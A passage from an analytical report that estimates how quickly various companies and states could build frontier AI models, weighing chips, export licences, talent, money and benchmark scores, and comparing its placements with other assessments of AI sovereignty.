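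Humain could instead rent all the chips abroad and skip the site. The average would fall only from 41 months to about 33, not by the two years this might seem to save, because the team then becomes the binding gate. Humain could also start its experiments on the chips it already expects in 2027 and move to the new site when it opens. The final run would then start as soon as both the site and the experiments are ready, and the average would fall to about 34 months. The research programme would be thin, though, because the 2027 chips amount to 27,000 H100e, and a programme ending in a run of this size normally uses 210,000 to 530,000 for a year.

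Every version needs the US government's approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These have about the same 8-bit speed as GB200s, so the licence covers around 88,000 H100e, well under half of what the run requires. Saudi Arabia has money and a site, but we can't put a date on the run unless it gets larger licences.

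### A firm with many chips and no leading model

Microsoft is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, but it has relied on OpenAI for its best models. Until late 2025 it had little choice, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the size of any model it trained (Fortune, 2025). The binding gate was OpenAI's permission, which an analyst who looked only at Microsoft's chips would have missed. After the two companies renegotiated, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a "superintelligence" team on 6 November 2025.

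That is a good date to start the clock. The target is a model within six months of the leader on a general index.

| Task | Months | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0–6 | Microsoft owns them, but customers are using most of them |
| Site and power | 0–9 | Large sites were open or nearly so |
| Team | 6–12 | It had a team already, though not one with a leading model |
| Data | 3–6 | Large budget, many products |
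| Experiments | 5–9 | It had trained a sizeable model before |
| Final run | 2–3 | |
| Post-training | 1–3 | |

The total is 14 to 27 months, or January 2027 to February 2028, with the team as the limiting gate. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) reports that Suleyman aims to reach the state of the art "certainly by 2027", which roughly matches this estimate.

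Microsoft's progress since then gives some reason for doubt. Its MAI-1-preview, which used about 15,000 H100s, ranked 13th for text on the public comparison site LMArena in August 2025, according to Dataconomy (2025). Its next base model, MAI-Base-1, used 8,192 GB200s, according to Lockwood's notes on Microsoft's models. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that MAI-Base-2 took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s. Those chips equal about 40,000 H100e, and at SK Telecom's speed the run comes to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirteenth of Grok 4's. If the largest runs are now ten times the size of Grok 4's, the lag formula with better algorithms puts such a model almost two years behind. Strong post-training could close part of the gap. Otherwise Microsoft needs a far larger run in 2027, which would mean taking chips from paying customers. Epoch AI does not know how much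 compute Microsoft's own lab gets, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft is doing this.

Meta is a useful check on these ranges because it was in a similar position in June 2025, when it began hiring for its new laboratory. The same table would have given it 14 to 27 months, but it took about ten. In April 2026 its Muse Spark scored 52 on a general index, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The formula overestimated the time because Meta began experimenting before its team was complete. The Decoder reports that, by Meta's own account, the company rebuilt its pre-training methods over nine months, which must have overlapped with most of the hiring. An analyst should probably allow for the same overlap at any firm that already has a working research group. For Microsoft, that would bring the early end of the range forward to late 2026,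 which has almost passed without a leading model.

### xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral

Three companies founded in 2023 got close to the frontier quickly, so their records are a good test of the method. After the parallel part, the formula allows each company 3 to 9 months for experiments, 2 or 3 for the final run and 1 to 3 for post-training. The parallel part is 12 to 24 months for xAI, which needed a data centre. It is 6 to 12 for DeepSeek, which had chips but a young team, and 3 to 6 for Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta and could rent chips.

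| Company | Founded | Model near the frontier | Compute for that model | Months taken | Formula's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, on a cluster of 100,000 or more H100s | 23 | 18–39 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its base model, on 2,048 H800s | 18 | 12–27 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | Under €20 million of training compute | 10 | 9–21 |

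All three fall inside their ranges, but this is weaker support than it seems because the ranges are wide and were chosen partly in hindsight, and all three companies succeeded. Inflection AI also got close to GPT-4 about two years after its founding, but it gave up within weeks, so a good estimate of when a company will reach the frontier is little help in predicting whether it will stay there.

For xAI, the formula gets the date roughly right only because two errors cancel out. An analyst in 2023 would have overestimated the construction time and not foreseen the late start. xAI spent its first year or so training smaller models, partly on rented chips, and tried to arrange the computing for Grok 3 through Oracle's cloud before deciding to buy its own. The data centre then took four months, not 12 to 24.

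DeepSeek is the case most likely to have misled an analyst. In mid-2023 the best public model was GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A run of that size would take about 377 days on 2,048 H800s at SK Telecom's speed, so an analyst using GPT-4 as the threshold would have concluded that DeepSeek needed several times as many chips. But DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, came out 21 months after GPT-4. If better algorithms cut the computation needed 2.5-fold a year, the run would take only about 76 days by then. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on that cluster. An analyst using this method would therefore have predicted DeepSeek's success only by allowing the compute threshold to fall over time.

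Counting from DeepSeek's founding also understates how long the company took to reach R1. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already employed AI researchers and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted them. R1 came several years after the fund's first large chip purchases.

Whether Mistral got near the frontier depends on how close counts as near. Its own tests placed Mistral Large second only to GPT-4 among models that customers could access over the internet, but GPT-4 was then almost a year old. The company has since fallen well behind, and Leicht considers neither it nor other European and Canadian developers a good enough model for a frontier project. A new start-up also couldn't repeat Mistral's route. If it spent €20 million on compute at Denain and Wu's prices, it would get 7 to 15 million chip-hours, between a sixtieth and a thirtieth of Grok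 4's training run. An estimate for a company founded now has to start from the current cost of reaching the frontier, however quickly companies founded in 2023 got there.

### Errors to check for

Old data can mislead even when it comes from a careful source. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points in April 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) lists the same model at 43 in August, presumably because the index had become harder. An analyst who compared the April score with Muse Spark 1.2's 54 would think that Meta had gained two points in four months, when it had gained 11 on a single scale. Information about contracts also goes out of date. Anyone who still assumed in 2026 that OpenAI could cap the size of Microsoft's models would have left Microsoft off the list.

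Gates are rarely independent. Researchers join companies that have chips, so a late chip order can also delay hiring, and the two tasks no longer run fully in parallel. Substitutes can also fail together. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington refuses Humain the chips and a 20 per cent chance that it stops American cloud companies from renting to Humain. The chance of losing both could be close to 20 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent given by multiplying, because the same officials would make both decisions, probably for the same reason. Chips, rented compute and AI agents from American suppliers should count as one dependency unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

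Ambition is also easy to mistake for capacity. Humain's largest project is a 6-gigawatt campus, for which it chose an infrastructure contractor in September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The November loan for GPUs covers 25 megawatts, less than half a per cent of that. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its gigafactories, and OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips. By December, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, Abilene was running about 100,000 GB200s, while the Commission was still preparing its call for proposals.

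The moving frontier causes the largest errors. If Humain finished its run in April 2030, 40 months from now, the run would be the size of one from 2025. If the leaders' largest runs grow three- to fivefold a year until then, the lag formula puts Humain's model two and a half to three years behind, even with the best algorithms of 2030. The leaders may slow down. Epoch AI argued that longer construction times would slow the growth of compute and could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. But in May 2026 it still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have roughly quadrupled their compute by the end of the year.

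To allow for the frontier's growth, the analyst estimates a finishing date for today's target, works out what the frontier will need by that date, and repeats the calculation with the larger target until the date stops changing. The date settles after a few rounds for a firm whose compute is growing as fast as the leaders'. For a state whose compute is growing more slowly, each round pushes the date later, and the analyst should report how far behind the leaders the state would be instead of a catch-up date.

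## Place today's firms and states

An analyst can place most of the actors of late 2026 without fully estimating how long each would take to reach the frontier, because each misses a fairly obvious requirement. A few firms are at the frontier now, meaning they have a model within eight points of the leader on Epoch AI's index. Others could join them within about a year, using chips, money and people that no foreign government could plausibly withhold. Some have the team and the money but could reach the frontier only with permission, because a supplier state, in practice the United States, decides how many chips they get. The rest can maintain a model at least a generation behind the frontier, which at the current pace means a year or more.

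Each placement assumes that the actor makes a frontier model a priority but has only the money, licences and organisations visible in December 2026. Question marks indicate the least certain placements. For actors already at the frontier, the gate listed is the one most likely to make them lose their place there.

| Actor | Group | Binding gate | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At the frontier | Chips, which it rents | A supplier keeping its chips, or an order from Washington |
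| OpenAI | At the frontier | Chips, which it rents | The same, or a loss of investors' confidence |
| Google | At the frontier | The share of its chips that DeepMind gets | A decision by its managers |
| Meta | Within a year (?) | Methods and experienced people | A better large model |
| SpaceXAI | Within a year (?) | Methods and experienced people | A better large model |
| Microsoft | Within a year (?) | Experienced people | A much larger training run in 2027 |
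| Amazon | Within a year (?) | Chips promised to customers | Keeping more of them for its own models |
| Nvidia | Within a year (?) | Willingness to compete with its customers | A change of strategy |
| Alibaba | With permission | Chips | US licences, or more and better Chinese chips |
| ByteDance | With permission (?) | Methods now, chips from 2027 | Better post-training, then licences |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | With permission | Chips | US licences, or a share of a national pool |
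| Mistral | Behind | Money | A backer willing to spend tens of billions |
| Well-funded start-ups | Behind (?) | Money | A much larger funding round |
| United States | At the frontier, through its firms | Chips made in Taiwan | A break in Taiwanese supply |
| China | With permission (?) | Chips | Pooling its chips in one developer |
| United Arab Emirates | With permission (?) | Chips that Emirati companies control | Larger US licences |
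| Saudi Arabia | Behind | Large sites and the licences to fill them | Renting chips abroad while it builds |
| South Korea | Behind | Money for chips | Funding one team instead of several |
| Japan | Behind (?) | Experienced people | Recruiting a team with a record |
| United Kingdom | Behind | Chips that the government controls | A large cluster and a lab to use it |
| France and the EU | Behind (?) | An organisation that can pool chips | A joint project with one manager |
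| India | Behind | Money | A budget many times larger |
| Russia | Behind | Chips | Chinese chips in large numbers |

Most of the states marked as behind need American permission too, but permission alone would not get them to the frontier.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Google has been the least steady of the three leaders. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 30 September, was its first model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months, according to Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Google's previous large model scored 30. An analyst who went by scores alone would have dropped Google from the leaders over the summer and put it back in October, although its latency had hardly changed, since it had its chips and its laboratory the whole time.

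Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, ranked third in November behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the three companies held the top ten places by 8 December. Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the tenth model had 51.

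A second test gives a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues thought Neon was much improved but still overrated. Which of the three is ahead therefore depends on the test and when it is run.

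Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so they could lose their place if suppliers withheld chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, three of the suppliers named in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), also make their own models. This gives them a reason to withhold chips, although they would lose a very large customer. Anthropic spreads this risk by renting from several of them and from SpaceX.

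Google has more control because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's. Some of those are for Anthropic. Google still agreed to rent computing capacity in Memphis from SpaceX, so even the company with the best supply appears to be short of computing power.

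Woodward and Rogoyski call the leading labs commercially fragile, because investment far exceeds earnings and depends on continued confidence. If one of them ran out of money, they think another company would probably buy it. The buyer would then have a frontier team, which would still be in the United States.

### American firms that could join them

Meta was close to the top as recently as September. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described the company's next model as "a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents". By November, Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder 44, when Google's best model had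 about 60.

Meta's models had not got worse, but Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced its index with a harder version on 27 October, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released better models. Private questions or withheld answers make up 60 per cent of the new index. It also widened the gap between leaders and followers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best model on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. One likely reason is that followers do relatively well on public tests, whose questions their developers may have used to prepare them. Another is that the new index includes long scientific tasks, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent.

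Meta scores 44 on the new index, slightly below Moonshot's 46, but Meta could probably reach the frontier within a year and Moonshot probably could not. Meta's lab had about a million H100e at the end of 2025, and Meta can buy more without a licence. Moonshot has far less and can't freely buy or rent more. Chips are therefore unlikely to be what limits Meta. Its Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task to run, compared with $6.44 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but scores 17 points lower, so Meta seems to get less out of its computing power than Google does.

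SpaceXAI is the firm most likely to be in the wrong row. It would have counted as a frontier firm in August, because Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) scored its model at 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the best Claude. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a successor with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. In the company's own comparison, Grok 4.7 beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and electrical engineering but lost on most of the software tests. Newer models from all three leaders have since overtaken it.

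SpaceX has rented part of its Memphis capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company whose own lab was very short of chips would be unlikely to do that unless it needed the money more. SpaceXAI is therefore probably limited more by methods and people than by chips, though the evidence is indirect. It could return to the frontier with its next large model, in which case this placement would be off by a few months at most.

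Microsoft belongs here because its estimated range, January 2027 to February 2028, lies almost entirely within the next 14 months. But it has yet to train a model near the size of the leaders', and outsiders don't know how many chips its lab gets.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind the closed frontier. Amazon owns plenty of chips, but to train a much larger model it would have to use some that it now rents to others, including Anthropic, in which it has invested billions. It may reasonably prefer to keep renting them out.

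Nvidia could probably build a frontier model if its managers decided to, but it has not yet shown that its team can do a training run of that size. It publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, has a large research staff, and gets first access to its own chips. However, it makes its money by selling those chips to the companies it would be competing with, and it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

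These five are not behind the leaders on every kind of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Carbon on long office tasks in late October, when Carbon was the top model on the general index. A customer who cares mainly about such tasks might count different models as the frontier.

### Chinese developers

In January the best Chinese model was four points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Huxiu reports that by 8 December the gap was 18 points, and that the best Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, ranked twelfth with 47. From late October to early December the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Some of the change since January comes from the new test, and some of the recent change is probably timing, since developers improve in steps and American developers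 have just released several models. But the gap fits the other evidence that getting chips and copying both became harder in the autumn.

Alibaba has more computing power than the start-ups. Its Zhangbei site alone could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months, if it did nothing else. In August its Qwen3.8 Max was among the world's best models on two tests of long tasks. Alibaba has to share its chips with its customers, as Microsoft and Amazon do, but unlike them it can't simply order more from Nvidia.

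ByteDance is harder to place, because Chinese rivals with fewer resources have better models. More chips alone would probably not bring it to the frontier. Its main constraint seems to be its methods, including its reported refusal to train on other companies' model outputs. Chips may become the main constraint in February 2027, when foreign data centres will need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

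DeepSeek is short of computing power. According to an estimate cited by Huxiu, OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. That would leave DeepSeek with at most 50,000 B300s, or about 125,000 H100e, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of them for five months. DeepSeek has repeatedly done more with its chips than such figures suggest, but it would have to be extraordinarily efficient to make up a factor of 36, and the leaders would adopt any method it published.

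Moonshot has the strongest case for a higher place in the table. In October, its K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, which was the best score of any model. By a looser standard that counts any developer within six months of the leader, Moonshot is at the frontier now. The table lists it as needing permission because it would have to train larger models to stay there, and because it relied partly on copying from Claude, which Anthropic has made harder.

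Z.ai may also have trouble with money. Its GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01. Chinese developers used to attract customers with low prices. If they can no longer do so, they will depend even more on shareholders to pay for the chips they can get.

If Washington relaxed its controls, these companies could probably reach the frontier within about a year, because they already have teams that train large models. Otherwise, they are likely to stay ahead of everyone in the rows marked "Behind" but fall further behind the leaders during 2027. A large increase in Huawei's output would help them all, as would a court decision or a revised rule that reopened foreign data centres to them.

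### Mistral and the start-ups

Mistral is the strongest developer outside the United States and China, but it is far from the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats Mistral and the Canadian firm Cohere as boundary cases. Both train general-purpose models, but on outside estimates neither had, by 30 July 2026, trained one large enough to meet California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ FLOP. This is not conclusive, because DeepSeek's R1 came close to the leaders with less compute than that. However, Mistral also trails the leaders on general tests.

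Mistral's main constraint is money. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. A programme ending in a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost $5 billion to $27 billion. Mistral can rent or buy American chips, and it has people who have trained large models. A backer prepared to spend tens of billions would move it up the table, but it would then need US permission, because the chips would still be American.

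American start-ups led by former staff of the leading labs have a similar shortage of money, though they don't depend on a foreign supplier. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July, and Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October. None of these sums would cover even the cheapest version of the programme.

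The question mark is there because start-ups can raise money very quickly and disclose little. xAI took 23 months from its founding to a model near the frontier, but its owner could pay for 100,000 chips at once. An analyst should watch for a contract for several hundred thousand chips, which is hard to keep secret, and treat a famous founder only as evidence about talent.

### The United States and China as hosts

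All three firms at the frontier, and all five that could soon join them, are based in the United States. The US government can stop them from releasing a model, as it did to Anthropic in June, but it does not run them. "American capacity" therefore means what these firms can do within American law.

That capacity depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. If supplies stopped, American firms would keep the chips they had and stay ahead for some time, but they couldn't keep growing at the present rate. A slower problem is that fewer researchers are moving to the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers doing so has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone. Since much of the know-how moves with people, this would matter over a decade even if it makes no difference next year.

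China's placement is the least certain among the states. No Chinese firm meets the strict standard, but a state, unlike a firm, can take chips from several companies and give them to one. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Half of that would have roughly matched the part of OpenAI's fleet used for research. If the Chinese government had pooled chips on that scale, one developer might have reached the frontier in about a year without American permission.

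In practice the pool would be much less useful than its size suggests. It would mix Nvidia and Huawei chips, and software for one kind doesn't run well on the other. Some of the chips are in Malaysia, and others are serving customers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would be giving up revenue to help a rival. The government would also have to choose the right team, and South Korea's ministry turned down the one whose model later scored best. Pooling would also help less each year, because OpenAI's compute triples annually and China's supply is growing more slowly. A merger of Chinese labs, or an order to hand over chips, would be the clearest sign that Beijing was trying to pool compute.

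### The Gulf agreements

Under a partnership agreed between the two governments in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates gets secure access to American computing power in return for accepting export controls and limits on working with China (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*). The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. The Emirati AI company G42 had already started removing Chinese equipment in 2023, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

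Who would use the chips depends on the terms. Reuters reported at the time that G42 would get a fifth of the planned 500,000 chips a year and American companies would get the rest for their own data centres in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. That is about 88,000 H100e. Using all of them, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take seven months.

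These terms determine whether the UAE could build a frontier model or only an old one. If OpenAI's research fleet keeps tripling, it will have nearly 8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Two years of G42's share would be about half a million H100e, for which the lag formula (with better algorithms) gives a delay of about 16 months. Two years of the whole quota would be a million chips, or about 2.5 million H100e, for a delay of about seven months. The table lists the UAE as able to reach the frontier with permission, but it would need much broader permission than it has ever had, because it would have to use chips in its own country that Washington meant for American firms.

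The UAE has both a team and money. The university group behind K2-Horizon has trained a 375-billion-parameter model from scratch, which no Saudi developer has done. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024.

Saudi Arabia has also aligned with American rules on technology. Humain plans to spend over $100 billion on 2,200 megawatts of data centres, and in November 2025 it got the same authorisation as G42. Even if chip sales continue, Humain would probably not complete a training run of 2025 size before late 2029, when the leaders' runs will be far larger. Larger licences would help only if Humain also had somewhere to put the chips and people to use them. Renting chips abroad while it builds would save the most time, but would also need American approval.

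### Other states

South Korea comes closest to moving up. It has several teams that have trained large models from scratch, and its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the United States has a reason to keep supplying it with chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the government and four Korean business groups with more than 260,000 chips over several years. If those are as fast as GB200s, they equal about 650,000 H100e, three times what a run of Grok 4's size needs. But Samsung and Hyundai want their shares for factories and cars, and the government's share is at most 50,000. The teams in the national contest have about 1,000 chips each. The government could change this on its own by giving one team most of its chips.

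Japan has the money, and is one of the two biggest spenders in CNAS's index. Late in 2025 the Japanese government reportedly planned to spend about 1 trillion yen (a little over $6 billion) over five years on a domestic model of about a trillion parameters. That would fund one modest attempt, but over too long a period. Talent is the likelier constraint, because no Japanese team has recently trained a model near the frontier. The evidence on this is weaker than for South Korea, since Japan has had no public contest that would show how good its teams are. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as "selective fallback", which is much easier than building frontier AI.

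Britain has many skilled people but too few chips. London probably has more people with experience of building frontier AI than anywhere else outside the United States and China, but many of them work for Google DeepMind, whose models belong to Google. The government's largest AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, and would take almost ten years to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. A British project would need about forty times as many chips, for which it would depend on American sales, and an organisation that could hire people away from DeepMind.

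France has Mistral, cheap nuclear power and a president who wants European models. The EU as a whole could afford an attempt, but the main obstacle is that it still has no organisation that can combine member states' chips for one training run. A smaller group of countries with a single manager might do better, which is the main reason for the question mark. Woodward and Rogoyski add that industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. This raises the cost of every run but is unlikely to decide whether one happens, because chips cost so much more than power.

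India's programme focuses mostly on using AI. The government supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for health and education, and one of its planned supercomputers has Emirati funding. India's engineers are a strength, but many of the best work for American companies. The programme's entire five-year budget would barely cover the final training run of one frontier model.

Russia has good mathematicians and programmers but very few AI chips. The November 2021 edition of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, listed three machines belonging to the internet company Yandex with just under 4,000 Nvidia A100s between them, or about 1,200 H100e. The United States and its allies cut off sales of advanced chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Smugglers have presumably brought in more since, but nothing suggests tens of thousands. The new American limits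 on renting chips abroad also apply to Russian companies.

Russia has also lost talent. Many engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024 Yandex's foreign business became Nebius, an Amsterdam company that now rents out Nvidia chips. Even so, in November 2025 the state-controlled bank Sber released a 702-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained from scratch. Russia can therefore maintain its own model, though one well behind the frontier. China could help it narrow the gap by selling it Huawei chips, but Chinese developers want more of those than Huawei can make.

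Following behind the frontier is getting cheaper, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can always build last year's model. They roughly estimate that running an open-weight model on domestic computers for government work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting one to a national language costs a few million.

This option also depends partly on foreign permission. In July the US government was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models, and 179 technology founders and companies wrote to officials to argue against tying rules to publication itself. Beijing could also stop its firms from releasing their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping copies of the weights, and the computers to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

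### How other assessments compare

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is "credibly on a path to independent frontier capability". The table supports this, since every other state in it would need imported chips, Chinese ones for Russia and American ones for the rest. But they call China a producer state, while the table does not place it at the frontier. They wrote in August, before the new index and the November export rule. Kimi K3 had appeared a few weeks earlier, all fifty top-ranked models came from the two countries, and the gap between them looked small. They also ask where leading models come from, whereas the strict standard counts only the developers closest to the best. With a six-month margin, the table would place China at the frontier too.

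Other assessments reach the same broad conclusion. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology, and thinks even the United States can't control everything it needs. Song and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute say that training frontier models isn't feasible for most countries. These assessments and Woodward and Rogoyski's survey of national programmes are not fully independent evidence, because the survey drew on both organisations.

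*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) gives a quite different ranking. It assesses how far 12 countries and blocs control their AI and could keep it running through a shock, across energy, computing, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It rates the United States and China as fully sovereign, and South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as partly sovereign. The EU and Britain are only beginning to reduce their dependence.

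The Netherlands owes its place in the ranking to ASML's lithography machines, which give the Dutch government real influence over who else can make chips but don't help anyone in the Netherlands train a model. Britain ranks below Saudi Arabia although it has far more people who could build a frontier model. The ranking measures bargaining power and resilience, so a state that is strong in one segment can rank higher than its chance of finishing a model would justify. The ranking may still be a better guide than latency for a government that wants to know whose threats to take seriously.

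The clearest disagreement comes from Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which argues that European and other "bridge powers" could pool enough existing and planned computing power to produce frontier models in the next few years. It concedes that keeping up would probably take much more investment. Song and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of AI compute is outside the United States and China. If 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, that tenth was about 1.2 to 1.6 million. That is plenty for a training run of Grok 4's size, but American cloud companies own a good deal of it, and much of the rest is already in use.

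The Oxford blueprint also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But Woodward and Rogoyski think a state starting with little capability can't hire a research workforce at national scale. The 87 include anyone who grew up in Canada or France and now works in California, and citations are a poor guide to who can keep a training run going. If a fifth of the 87 moved home in one year, that would be about 17 people across a dozen countries. They might attract others, which is how Meta rebuilt its lab, but Meta could give its recruits chips on the day they arrived.

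In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Later that year, however, Leicht argued that a country that wants a truly sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier, because the frontier seems to matter so much and America seems so unreliable. In a podcast interview with Reed, Leicht warned that a country without economic leverage could do little if the dominant power wanted its land or a military base.

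The change of mind was more about whether the United States can be trusted than whether the project would work. Leicht's project fits the table's account of feasibility reasonably well. A coalition with the $500 billion Leicht proposes would move from "Behind" to "With permission", because it would have to rent or buy most of its chips from American companies.

Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues against dismissing the plans of Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia, using South Korean steel as its example. Foreign experts doubted that South Korea should make steel, yet by 1981 the World Bank called the state-backed POSCO the world's most efficient producer. Forecasts that latecomers can't catch up have a bad record, and DeepSeek is a more recent example.

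But POSCO built its first mill with Japanese money and engineers, so it too needed a supplier state's permission. Steel mills also become outdated more slowly than AI models. The best mill of 1973 was still a good one in 1981, while a developer that took eight years to match today's best AI model would have something that anyone could download for free.
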